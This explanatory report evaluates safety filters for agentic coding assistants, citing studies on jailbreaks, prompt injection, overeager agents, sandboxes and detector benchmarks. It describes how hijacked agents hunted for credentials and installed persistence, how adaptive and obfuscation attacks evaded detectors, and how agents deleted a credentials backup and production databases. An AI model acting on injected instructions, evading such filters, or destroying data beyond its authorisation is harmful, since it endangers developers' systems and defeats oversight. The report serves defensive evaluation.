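# Filters against jailbreaks, prompt injection and insecure code in AI coding assistants: how well they work

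## What can go wrong with a coding assistant, and where do the filters sit?

An AI coding assistant is a program that connects a large language model to a software project. Early ones suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. Those of late 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, work as agents. The developer describes a task, and the model carries it out through tool calls, which are requests to the surrounding software to open a file, run a command, fetch a web page or change code. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, describe a typical session in which a developer types something like "add a new feature" and the assistant reads the project's files, plans the work, opens the terminal, installs what it needs and runs the tests.

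Many assistants run on the developer's machine, with the developer's access to files and accounts. Others run on a server. For example, GitHub Copilot's "cloud agent" takes on an issue (a bug report or request filed with the project), works in a temporary environment and opens a pull request. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a person can inspect and merge into the repository, where the project keeps its code and history.

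Until recently, Claude Code asked for the user's approval before most actions, such as running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). From August 14, 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default instead on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Much of the protection now depends on filters, which are automatic checks that examine text, a command or a program and then pass it, block it, attach a warning or send it elsewhere.

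### Who causes the failure

A jailbreak is an input that an adversarial user gives a model to make it do something its developer has trained or told it not to do. With a coding assistant, this is usually help with a cyberattack, such as writing ransomware, but anything that breaks the developer's rules counts, even if it does little harm. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon used prompts to get Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1.

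How serious this was is disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and describes the output as routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked as a precaution. Anthropic had shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who called the government's response "way out of line" with the report's contents in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). However serious it was, it was a jailbreak, because the user got past the developer's block.

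In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. A third party plants instructions in material the assistant reads, such as a file or web page, and these redirect it from the user's task. This works because the developer's request, the project files and the fetched web page all reach the model in one stream of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Liu and colleagues point out that no structural boundary separates the trusted part from the rest. The instructions can be in a configuration file, a message in a connected chat service, a filename, or one of the rule files and "skills" that developers download to guide their assistants. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk of 3,984 skills from public registries, 13.4% of which had critical security problems.

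Prompt injection is more dangerous in a coding agent than in an ordinary chatbot because the resulting commands run with the developer's privileges, while a chatbot only produces a bad answer that the user can discard. In tests by Liu and colleagues, hijacked assistants searched the disk for cloud credentials, created user accounts and installed scheduled jobs to maintain the attacker's access. When its first search ran too slowly, one assistant narrowed it without being told to, so an attacker doesn't need to know how the victim's machine is laid out.

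A coding assistant can also produce insecure code when no attacker is involved in writing it. The request is legitimate and nobody has tampered with the files, but the model writes working code with a security hole. It may put a visitor's input straight into a database query, or leave a password in the source. Security specialists classify such defects with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers each type of software weakness. The database mistake is CWE-89, SQL injection. A CVE number identifies one disclosed flaw in one product, and its record often gives the CWE type as well. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) lists CVE-2025-59536 in Claude Code, a code injection flaw (CWE-94) that let older versions run code from an untrusted project before the user had agreed to trust it. Naming a type of weakness is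 much easier than defining, in a form that software can check, whether a particular program is insecure.

Finally, an agent may go beyond what its user authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate problem from injection and lack of skill. It defines an action as overeager if the prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and the action either changes something or reads from a location marked in advance as sensitive. In the paper's example, a user asks for a folder of five files to be tidied. Two are rubbish, but another is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agents shown deleted that backup while completing the task as stated. The paper also cites real losses. In 2025 an agent from the company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records, and in 2026 a Cursor agent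 erased the production database of the company PocketOS along with its backup.

Qu and colleagues then ran 500 such scenarios on four products, about 7,500 runs, without a permission classifier. On Claude Code, they compared paired scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user consented to. The overeager rate was 0.0% with the statement and 17.1% without it. The surrounding software mattered even more. OpenHands, an agent that stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The rate for a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a later benchmark, likewise traces the differing patterns of misbehaviour to the tools that each product gives its model. In Qu and colleagues' tests, changing the model within one product still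 shifted the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points, so training matters too. But developers who want less overreach have good reason to work on the checks outside the model.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two further causes. An agent can misjudge how much an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. It could also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote at the time that it had not seen this in practice.

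### One request, four places for a filter

Suppose a developer types "fix this bug and open a pull request".

The sentence goes to the model's provider, where a prompt classifier, typically a smaller model trained for this job, checks it for signs of misuse. Such classifiers can also check the main model's replies. Anthropic passes a blocked Fable 5 request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the same arrangement in Codex in early 2026, with suspicious traffic going from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* adds that developers who reach its models through the programming interface can temporarily lose access once suspicious activity passes a threshold. A plain bug fix should get through, since Anthropic lists debugging and secure coding among the uses its classifiers should leave alone. However, the classifier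 it added after the Amazon report flags harmless coding requests more often than the previous one did.

The model now starts to read the bug report, the source files, an error log and perhaps a page of documentation. If someone has planted instructions in the bug report, the prompt classifier could not have caught them, because the developer's own prompt was harmless. An injection detector checks the material that tools return before the model reads it. The detector in Claude Code leaves suspect text in place and adds a warning that directs the model back to the user's request. Simple rules can also filter some of this material without using a model. GitHub removes text hidden from human readers of an issue, such as HTML comments, and withholds from its cloud agent all comments by people without write access to the repository.

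After finding the cause of the bug, the model proposes actions such as changing a file, installing a library, running the tests or pushing the result. An action classifier is a model that allows or blocks each proposed command or tool call before it runs. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what the Claude Code classifier blocks by default, including sending sensitive data to outside addresses, deploying to production and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. A check at this point has the advantage that it can block a harmful action without identifying its cause. Deleting a database is equally bad whether a poisoned file prompted it or the agent mistook the database for an obstacle, and Anthropic makes the same argument for blocking harmful actions whatever their cause.

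Flawed code easily passes this check, though, because writing a file is ordinary work. In the design Anthropic describes, edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because the developer can review them later through version control. Security flaws therefore have to be found in the finished code. A code scanner looks for them there, usually by static analysis, which means without running the program.

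According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026), the agent checks its code before asking for review. It runs the project's own tests and its linter, a tool that flags style problems and likely errors. It also runs CodeQL, GitHub's static-analysis tool, checks newly added libraries against a database of known vulnerabilities, and searches the code for passwords and keys. It tries to fix any problems it finds before it requests a review. Since June 2026, the same security scans have run by default on code from Claude and Codex agents working in GitHub repositories, according to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026). A person still makes the final decision on Copilot's work. The cloud agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and the user who requested it cannot give the required approval.

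The scanner also matters for prompt injection. Liu and colleagues found that removing an assistant's direct access to the terminal did not fully stop the attacks, because a hijacked assistant could write malicious calls into source files that the developer would later run. A scanner offers little protection against overreach, since a deleted backup or a leaked token may leave no trace in the pull request.

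### Refusals and sandboxes

Developers also train models to refuse some requests without any filter. OpenAI, for example, trains its Codex models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and runs classifiers as well. A refusal comes from the same network that a jailbreak targets, and that network also has a task to finish. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, and that a separate reviewer with a narrower job is easier to test and improve. A separate filter is also quicker to change. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report with a new classifier in under three weeks, and reports that it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. But classifiers are also models that make mistakes, and users can jailbreak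 them too.

A sandbox is a different kind of protection because it doesn't judge content. It uses the operating system to limit what code can reach, regardless of what the code does or who wanted it to run. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes Codex's sandbox, which determines what the agent can technically do, from its approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. By default, Codex on a developer's machine can write only within the current workspace and has no network access.

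A sandbox needs to restrict both network and file access. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that a hijacked agent with an open network could send away the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, while one with unrestricted access to the file system could tamper with the computer until it regained network access. With both restrictions in place, a successful injection may achieve very little. Rashidi makes the more general point that hijacking a model achieves nothing if the layer that executes its commands refuses the action, and that even a well-behaved model can do damage if nothing constrains it.

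The organisers of the Pwn2Own hacking contest made a similar distinction in Berlin in 2026. Their coding-agent category excluded jailbreaks that crossed no security boundary, and entrants had to break in through ordinary use of the product. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three targets, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, so these boundaries can fail too.

A working sandbox does not block harmful actions within its limits. The credentials backup in the tidying example was in the folder the agent was supposed to work on, so a rule allowing writes to that folder would have allowed the deletion. A sandbox may also cover only some of the agent's actions. The one Anthropic describes for Claude Code applies to terminal commands and the programs they start, while the permission system controls the built-in file-editing tools. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a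 warning and runs the commands without it.

Codex combines the two by placing its action filter at the edge of the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 needed to go outside it, and a reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. This arrangement spares the developer hundreds of interruptions, but the reviewer does not check anything the agent does inside the sandbox.

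## How is a filter's effectiveness measured?

Counts of approvals and denials, like those for OpenAI's reviewing agent, don't show how many of the decisions were right. To measure that, a tester needs an oracle, which is a procedure for deciding which actions were dangerous. The oracle can be a panel of people, another model, or a program that checks whether a secret has left the machine. Once it has labelled every item, each of the filter's decisions can be classed as a hit (harmful and blocked), a miss (harmful and passed), a false alarm (harmless and blocked) or a correct pass (harmless and passed).

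The table below applies this to a million actions by coding agents, assuming only for illustration that one in 1,000 is dangerous. It uses the error rates that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's action classifier, which blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of dangerous ones.

| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 830 hits | 170 misses | 1,000 |
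| Harmless actions | 3,996 false alarms | 995,004 correct passes | 999,000 |

Recall is the share of dangerous actions that the filter catches, here 830 out of 1,000, or 83%. The false-negative rate is the share it misses, 17%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, 3,996 out of 999,000, or 0.4%. Precision is the share of blocks that are justified, 830 out of 4,826, or about 17%. Roughly five in six blocks stop something harmless, despite the low false-positive rate, because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones 999 to 1.

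Precision therefore depends on how common dangerous actions are where the filter is used. The same filter would have a precision of 68% if one action in 100 were dangerous, and 2% if one in 10,000 were. On a test set in which half the actions were attacks, its precision would be 99.5%, but a developer could infer almost nothing about daily use from that figure.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is even less helpful when danger is rare. This filter's accuracy is 99.6%, which is lower than the 99.9% a filter would score if it never blocked anything.

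Whether 17% precision is tolerable depends on how much disruption a false alarm causes. In Claude Code, the agent usually finds another approach after a block, so a false alarm typically causes one retry. If a person had to read all 4,826 alerts to find the 830 real ones, they would probably soon start clicking through them without reading, as users did with approval requests.

### Moving the threshold

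Many filters assign a score to what they check and block anything above a threshold. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that has a language model grade each prompt from 0 to 100, once for maliciousness and once for harmlessness. The filter combines the two grades into one score and by default blocks prompts that score above 50. Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms.

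A recall figure is close to meaningless without a false-positive rate. The maliciousness grade helps the filter catch attacks, and the harmlessness grade helps it avoid blocking harmless prompts. With both grades, the filter let through 2.5% of attacks and blocked 1.9% of harmless prompts. Without the harmlessness grade, it let through only 1.2% of attacks but blocked 29% of harmless prompts. Without the maliciousness grade, it blocked almost no harmless prompts but let through 48% of attacks. QGuard, another filter in the same comparison, stopped every attack but also blocked nearly 100% of harmless prompts.

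Anthropic's action classifier balances false alarms against misses in two stages. The first is fast and errs on the side of blocking, and the second is slower and rechecks only what the first has flagged. The second stage can clear false alarms but can't catch dangerous actions the first one missed, so adding it can only raise the false-negative rate. Anthropic measured an 8.5% false-positive rate and a 6.6% false-negative rate for the first stage alone, against 0.4% and 17% for both together. In the example of a million actions, the second stage removes about 81,000 false alarms and lets through 104 more dangerous actions, or one for every 780 false alarms avoided. This makes the second stage worth adding if the typical miss overwrites a scratch file, but not if it deletes a production database.

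### What repetition does

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, that is 63%. The same formula applies to false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeating a harmful request can succeed without a jailbreak. The study used 50 harmful requests and Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request, a Qwen3 model acting as judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, while an informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%. Llama 2 is far behind current models, so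 these rates will not apply to them, but a single refusal is weak evidence about any model that samples its answers at random.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. Suppose one request in ten has a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other nine have none. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts at each request, only about 10% of requests will have succeeded, while the formula predicts 63%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this variation with a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The chance that *N* attempts on one request all fail then shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α). With α = 0.1, doubling the number of attempts lowers this chance by only about 7%, whereas under the formula it squares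 the chance.

Attempts may also not be independent because the attacker learns from each refusal. Each attempt then has a better chance than the last, and the formula understates the risk. But resending the same text to a filter that always gives the same answer doesn't improve the attacker's chances. Products can also limit *k*. Claude Code, for example, stops the agent and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

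An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewords the request with one that wraps it in fiction. When rewording had up to 25 attempts and fiction had one, rewording succeeded 64% of the time and fiction 32%. When both had up to five, the rates were 16% for rewording and 66% for fiction. The second comparison also gave the rewording attack one starting point instead of five, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

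### What small samples allow

The 17% false-negative rate rests on 52 dangerous actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. To see which true rates are compatible with that, a tester can solve

(*p̂* − *p*)² = *z*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

for *p*, where *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The two solutions are the ends of the interval. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, uses this method for attack success rates. For nine misses in 52 cases it gives roughly 9% to 30%, so the 170 misses in the table could be anything from about 90 to 300.

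The 0.4% false-positive rate comes from 10,000 real actions, and the same calculation puts it between 0.3% and 0.5%. The imbalance between harmless and dangerous actions is hard to avoid because harmless ones are plentiful, while a real dangerous one can enter a test only after it happens and someone notices and labels it. The interval does not account for dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

A test in which no attack succeeds needs a different calculation. If the true success rate is *p*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is a reasonable upper bound on the success rate. In a test of Claude Code that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded, which gives an upper bound of about 0.4%.

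But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If a scenario that fails once nearly always fails again, the nine repeats add little information and the effective sample size is closer to 72. The bound is then about 4%, ten times higher. The correct bound depends on how similar the repeats' results tend to be, which can't be estimated when every result is zero.

When a test has produced some successes, *Cortex* handles the problem by resampling whole scenarios. The tester draws scenarios at random with replacement, keeps all the attempts on each one together, and recalculates the success rate. Repeating this many times shows how much the rate varies. The report also counts an adaptive attack with several steps as one trial, because its steps are not independent. Resampling cannot help with 720 failures, because every new sample would also have a success rate of zero.

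Both bounds assume that future attacks will come from the same pool as the tested ones. They don't cover other kinds of attack, which a real attacker has good reason to try.

### Passing the filter and succeeding

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak filters (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), reports two rates because an attack can pass the filter and still fail to get a harmful answer. The pass rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that the filter lets through. The attack success rate is the share that the filter lets through and that also get a response meeting the attacker's harmful goal.

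The gap between them can be very large. Zhang and colleagues ran six kinds of jailbreak against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with a range of filters in front of it:

| Filter on the prompt | Attacks the filter passed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard | 70.1% | 9.2% |
| WildGuard | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 40.7% | 2.7% |

A filter's value depends on whether it blocks attacks that would succeed against the model behind it, so it may change when the developer changes the model. Llama Guard blocked 30% of the attacks, but the success rate barely changed because most of those attacks would have failed without the filter. WildGuard and Prompt Guard let through almost the same share of attacks, but more than twice as many succeeded with WildGuard. The main difference was an attack spread over several turns of conversation, which succeeded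 23% of the time against the model without a filter. Prompt Guard blocked all of these attacks, while WildGuard let 96% of them through.

The pass rate is an even weaker measure of effectiveness when a filter checks the model's replies instead of the prompts. Llama Guard passed 98% of the replies it checked, but many of them were presumably refusals, which a good filter should pass.

The attack success rate has the opposite weakness, since a robust model can make a poor filter look good. In the test with 720 attempts, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with the action classifier switched off. With it switched on, the rate was zero, which is good for users but very weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness.

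### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test set is a collection of attacks written before the test and not changed in response to the filter. It is easy to rerun and tests every filter on the same attacks. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) used such sets in *BELLS-O* to compare 33 filters from 17 developers. They left out prompts that an attacker had optimised against a particular model, because such prompts are tied to that model, and kept only the typical patterns of those attacks. This is sensible for a comparison, but it means the scores measure how well a filter recognises known forms of attack.

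In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises prompts after seeing what the defence blocks. Zhang and colleagues also ran three attacks that rewrite their prompts using feedback from both the model and the filter. Average success against a system with Llama Guard was at least 40%, compared with about 9% for the six attacks above. Some of that increase is probably because the attacks adapt to the model as well as to the filter. Prompt Guard, which had seemed effective, let through 93% of the prompts from one of the three adaptive attacks.

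However, the result of an adaptive test depends on how well the attack searches. A different method, which searches for a suffix that gets the filter to allow the prompt, succeeded against Llama Guard only 5.7% of the time. A successful adaptive attack demonstrates a weakness, but when one fails, a better attacker or a larger budget might still succeed. This matters most when a filter's designers also run the attack, as Zhang and colleagues did for SelfGrader.

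Once a developer has tuned a filter on a fixed set of attacks, the filter's score on that set also no longer predicts much about how it will handle other attacks. One remedy is to withhold some attacks from the developer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks on Claude Code's classifier, then tested the revised classifier on a second set that Anthropic never saw. The revised classifier caught about half of the attacks in the second set that it had previously missed. This is better evidence than a retest on the first set, though the second set was also fixed.

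### How often the judge is wrong

An attack success rate also depends on how researchers decide which attacks succeeded. Reading thousands of replies takes a lot of work, so they mostly use an automatic judge. The crudest kind searches a reply for refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreaks that translate the request into languages with little training data. The success rate was 96.0% according to the phrase search and 2.7% according to a Qwen3 judge with a detailed rubric. Many replies contained no refusal because the model had only translated the request back into English. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 replies that the researchers reviewed were such translations.

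More sophisticated judges disagree almost as much. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 60 harmful questions to GPT-4o-mini using 11 jailbreak methods, discarded the obvious refusals and labelled the remaining 330 replies by hand. They counted a reply as a success only if it showed an understanding of the question and answered it completely. 73 replies (22%) met that standard. They then ran existing judges on the same replies. The last column below is calculated from their other figures.

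| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 23.6% | 98.6% | 92% |
| HarmBench classifier | 80.3% | 53.5% | 84.9% | 35% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.9% | 69.2% | 25.7% | 8% |
| Llama Guard with a refusal search | 77.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 93.2% | 94.5% | 22% |

JailbreakRadar counts partial and indirect help as success, so some of its disagreement with the human labels comes from a different definition of success. The next three judges have nearly the same accuracy, but a paper using them would report a success rate of 35%, 8% or zero for the same replies. Llama Guard was 77.9% accurate without identifying a single successful jailbreak, because most of the attacks had failed.

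JailMeter, the paper's own judge, splits a reply into pieces and extracts those relevant to the original question. It trims them over several rounds before deciding whether what remains is a full answer. This is meant to keep role-play and other padding introduced by the jailbreak from distorting the verdict.

JailMeter's 97.3% comes from its designers' own dataset, and an outside comparison was less favourable. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six judges on the 330 replies from that dataset and on a second human-labelled set, using one recent Qwen model for every judge that needs a general language model. The best on both sets was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It wrongly counted 3.9% of failed attacks as successes on the JailMeter replies and 5.8% on the other set. StrongREJECT came second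 and the HarmBench classifier third, both ahead of JailMeter on its own data. StrongREJECT's accuracy there was 93.0%, compared with 80.9% in Huang and colleagues' test, where GPT-4o-mini applied the rubric. Identifying a judge therefore requires naming both the rubric and the model that applies it.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found similar instability on 596 human-labelled replies. Three general language models used as judges had recall of 6% to 65%. The HarmBench classifier had a recall of 97% and a precision of 84%, but the replies came from its own validation set, which probably favours it. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful reply reversed the language models' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) adds that a judge that works on one model's replies can do worse on another's, so checking a judge once is not enough.

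Judge errors also accumulate when a test samples many replies to the same request. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and a test counts a request as jailbroken if any of its 100 replies is flagged. If the errors are independent, 63% of requests will appear jailbroken even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Tests of coding agents can sometimes avoid this problem, because a program can check directly whether a file is gone or a password has reached the attacker's server.

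### Test data that flatters a filter

Writing thousands of harmful prompts by hand is slow, so testers often generate some of them with a model. Waibl and colleagues found a problem with this while building BELLS-O. In their first run, a small Mistral model tested as a filter detected about 97% of harmful requests, well ahead of the other filters. They were suspicious because an uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic part of the test. Their explanation is that a model leaves statistical regularities in its text that a related model can detect. The filter would then be recognising the related model's style as well as the harmful content.

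When the researchers had a model from outside the test rewrite the 380 synthetic harmful prompts, the Mistral filter's score fell three points to 94%. No other filter's score changed materially, which is evidence against the idea that rewriting had simply made the prompts harder. Most of the harmful prompts were not synthetic and were left unchanged, so the effect on the rewritten ones must have been larger than three points. In a later check, the synthetic prompts gave Mistral models no greater advantage than they gave other filters. The researchers did not test for the fingerprint independently, so its role remains a plausible inference.

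The same kind of overlap can affect judges. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, one Qwen3 model rewrote the prompts for a persuasion-based attack and later judged the results. It rated 52.7% of those attacks successful, the highest rate it gave any method, while a separately trained classifier rated 6.7% successful. The overlap may not be the cause, since the two judges also disagreed about attacks that didn't involve Qwen3, but using separate models for the two jobs would have avoided this doubt.

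## How well do jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors work?

A detector classifies text as a jailbreak, a prompt injection or harmless. Companies that build AI products can train their own detector, pay for one or download one. Most available detectors use one of two designs.

### A small classifier or a general model

The cheaper design is a small classifier. Its developer takes a language model that has already learned the general patterns of written text, often a relative of Google's BERT, and collects a large set of texts labelled as attacks or as harmless. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, *h*, and a final layer turns that list into an estimated probability that the text is an attack:

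*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Training adjusts the weights *w*, the constant *b* and the model underneath until *p* is close to 1 for most of the attacks and close to 0 for most of the harmless texts. In use, the detector computes *p* once for each text and flags it if *p* exceeds a threshold. Meta's Prompt Guard, the open research model PIGuard and a detector from the company Protect AI all work this way. Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while general language models typically have billions.

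The other design uses a general language model, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude, as a judge. Waibl and colleagues used a short prompt to ask the model whether the text is harmful, with only 1 or 0 allowed as an answer. This design needs no training on attacks, but its accuracy depends on how the prompt is worded. On plain requests, a longer prompt written like a content policy lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 93.9% to 86.1% and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 74.5% to 84.5%. The researchers used the short prompt for every model, so some of the scores below may understate what a model can do.

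A judge can also fail to return a usable verdict. The open model gpt-oss-20b returned one for only 13,960 of 19,049 prompts in the jailbreak tests. Waibl and colleagues excluded the other prompts from its scores, but a real product would have to either block them or let them through.

Some detectors fall between the two designs. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard, a language model with versions of 7 to 12 billion parameters, to begin its answer with "safe" or "unsafe". *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a model called ARBITER, which writes out the strongest harmless reading of a prompt and the strongest harmful one, compares them, and then gives a verdict along with the phrases that led to it. This could help with ambiguous requests, but the model has to write both readings and the comparison before it can block anything.

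A detector built on a language model might follow instructions in the text it is checking. Wang and colleagues tested this in June 2025 with 203 prompt injections. None of the injections diverted a detector from its task, but the detectors still classified many of them as safe.

### Speed and cost

Waibl and colleagues found that Prompt Guard 2 took about 0.03 seconds per prompt, GPT-5.2 took 1.25 seconds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 2.03 seconds. In the jailbreak tests, the typical general model was 37 times slower than the typical specialised detector. Some of that gap is network delay, which affected only the systems the researchers reached over the internet.

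The difference in speed adds up in a coding agent, which may read hundreds of files and command outputs in one session. Checking 200 of them one after another would take about six seconds at Prompt Guard 2's speed and over four minutes at GPT-5.2's. Long files would take longer. PIGuard took about 0.03 seconds per prompt on five of the six datasets, but 1.1 seconds on the sixth, which contained long prompts.

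Price depends more on the particular model. Checking 1,000 prompts cost about 2 cents with the smaller Prompt Guard 2 and 7 cents with PIGuard, compared with $1.05 for GPT-5.2 and $1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But GPT-5-nano, a small general model, cost 6 cents. Companies that run their own detector can also save money by processing many prompts at once. For ten detectors of harmful content, doing this and using a cheaper graphics card together cut the cost by a median factor of 26.

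Delay also depends on what the detector reads. A detector that checks the user's prompt can stop the main model before it does any work. One that checks the reply has to wait for it, but has more evidence to use. When Wang and colleagues tested the detector WildGuard on harmless prompts that sound toxic, it flagged more than 10% of them when it read only the prompt and fewer than 5% when it also read the reply. However, a coding agent may already have run a command by the time there is a reply to check.

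### Harmless requests in suspicious wording

The BELLS-O benchmark by Waibl and colleagues covers 33 systems, but not every system was run on every test. Most were tested on undisguised requests, 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless. The best specialised detectors and the best general models did about equally well on these requests. Qwen3Guard, a specialised detector, caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. The general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5%, flagged 0.3% of the harmless requests and took nearly four times as long.

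One hundred of the harmful requests were about malware, exploits or breaking into systems, the kind of misuse that matters most for a coding assistant. Qwen3Guard caught 99 of them and Llama Guard 4 caught 86. Microsoft's Azure text filter caught 7, in a single run, and Google's small ShieldGemma caught none. A filter that works well on hate speech or sexual content may therefore offer almost no protection against cyber misuse. The benchmark left out borderline requests, so these scores cover only the easy cases.

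Nineteen systems took the jailbreak tests, five of them dedicated detectors and 14 of them general models. The tests contain 19,049 prompts from four sources:

- The researchers took 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests and rewrote them using 13 jailbreak techniques, which gave 6,406 prompts.
- A tool called BET combined 148 building blocks in different ways and applied them to ten harmful requests and one harmless request, which gave 9,069 prompts.
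- The other two sources are public collections, WildJailbreak and In-the-Wild Jailbreak Prompts.

Waibl and colleagues label a prompt harmless if its request is harmless, even when it is written like a jailbreak. For example, if someone asks for a cake recipe through an elaborate role-play typical of jailbreaks, a detector that flags the prompt has made a false alarm.

The table shows seven of the 19 systems. The first three are dedicated detectors and the others are general models.

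| System | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests in jailbreak wording flagged | Injections caught | Harmless text in injection tests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95% | 82% | 96% | 14% |
| PIGuard | 73% | 59% | 92% | under 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 52% | 31% | 58% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 16% | 66% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 15% | 69% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 13% | 53% | 2% |
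| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 14% | 46% | under 1% |

Lakera Guard, a commercial product, had the highest detection rate at 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. It mostly detected jailbreak wording, regardless of the request inside it. The median false-positive rate was 50.4% for the dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the general models.

These rates do not describe ordinary traffic, where few harmless requests look like jailbreaks. Lakera Guard flagged 20.3% of the 300 plain harmless requests. That is far below 81.9% but still high, since nearly all the other systems flagged fewer than 3%.

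Whether all these false alarms are mistakes is also debatable. A bank might be happy for its customer-service chatbot to block anything that looks like a jailbreak, since its customers have little reason to write that way. False alarms matter more in a coding assistant, because developers who build and test AI products keep jailbreak prompts in their test files and need help with the code around them.

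All 836 harmless prompts from BET contain the same harmless sentence in different wrappings, yet BET counts for a third of each system's false-positive rate. This matters less than one might expect. Based on the published rates for the other two datasets with harmless prompts, the median false-positive rate without BET would be about 44% for the dedicated detectors and would stay at about 14% for the general models.

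Newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless requests and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 25.6%, but they caught nearly the same share of jailbreaks. GPT-5.4 flagged fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.2 but also caught fewer jailbreaks. The newest models tested date from early 2026, so this pattern may not hold for later ones.

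Nearly all the systems did poorly against some techniques that obscure the text of a request. With one of these techniques, 17 of the 19 systems caught fewer than half of the harmful prompts. However, the researchers did not send the prompts to a target model, so some of the missed ones may not have worked as jailbreaks.

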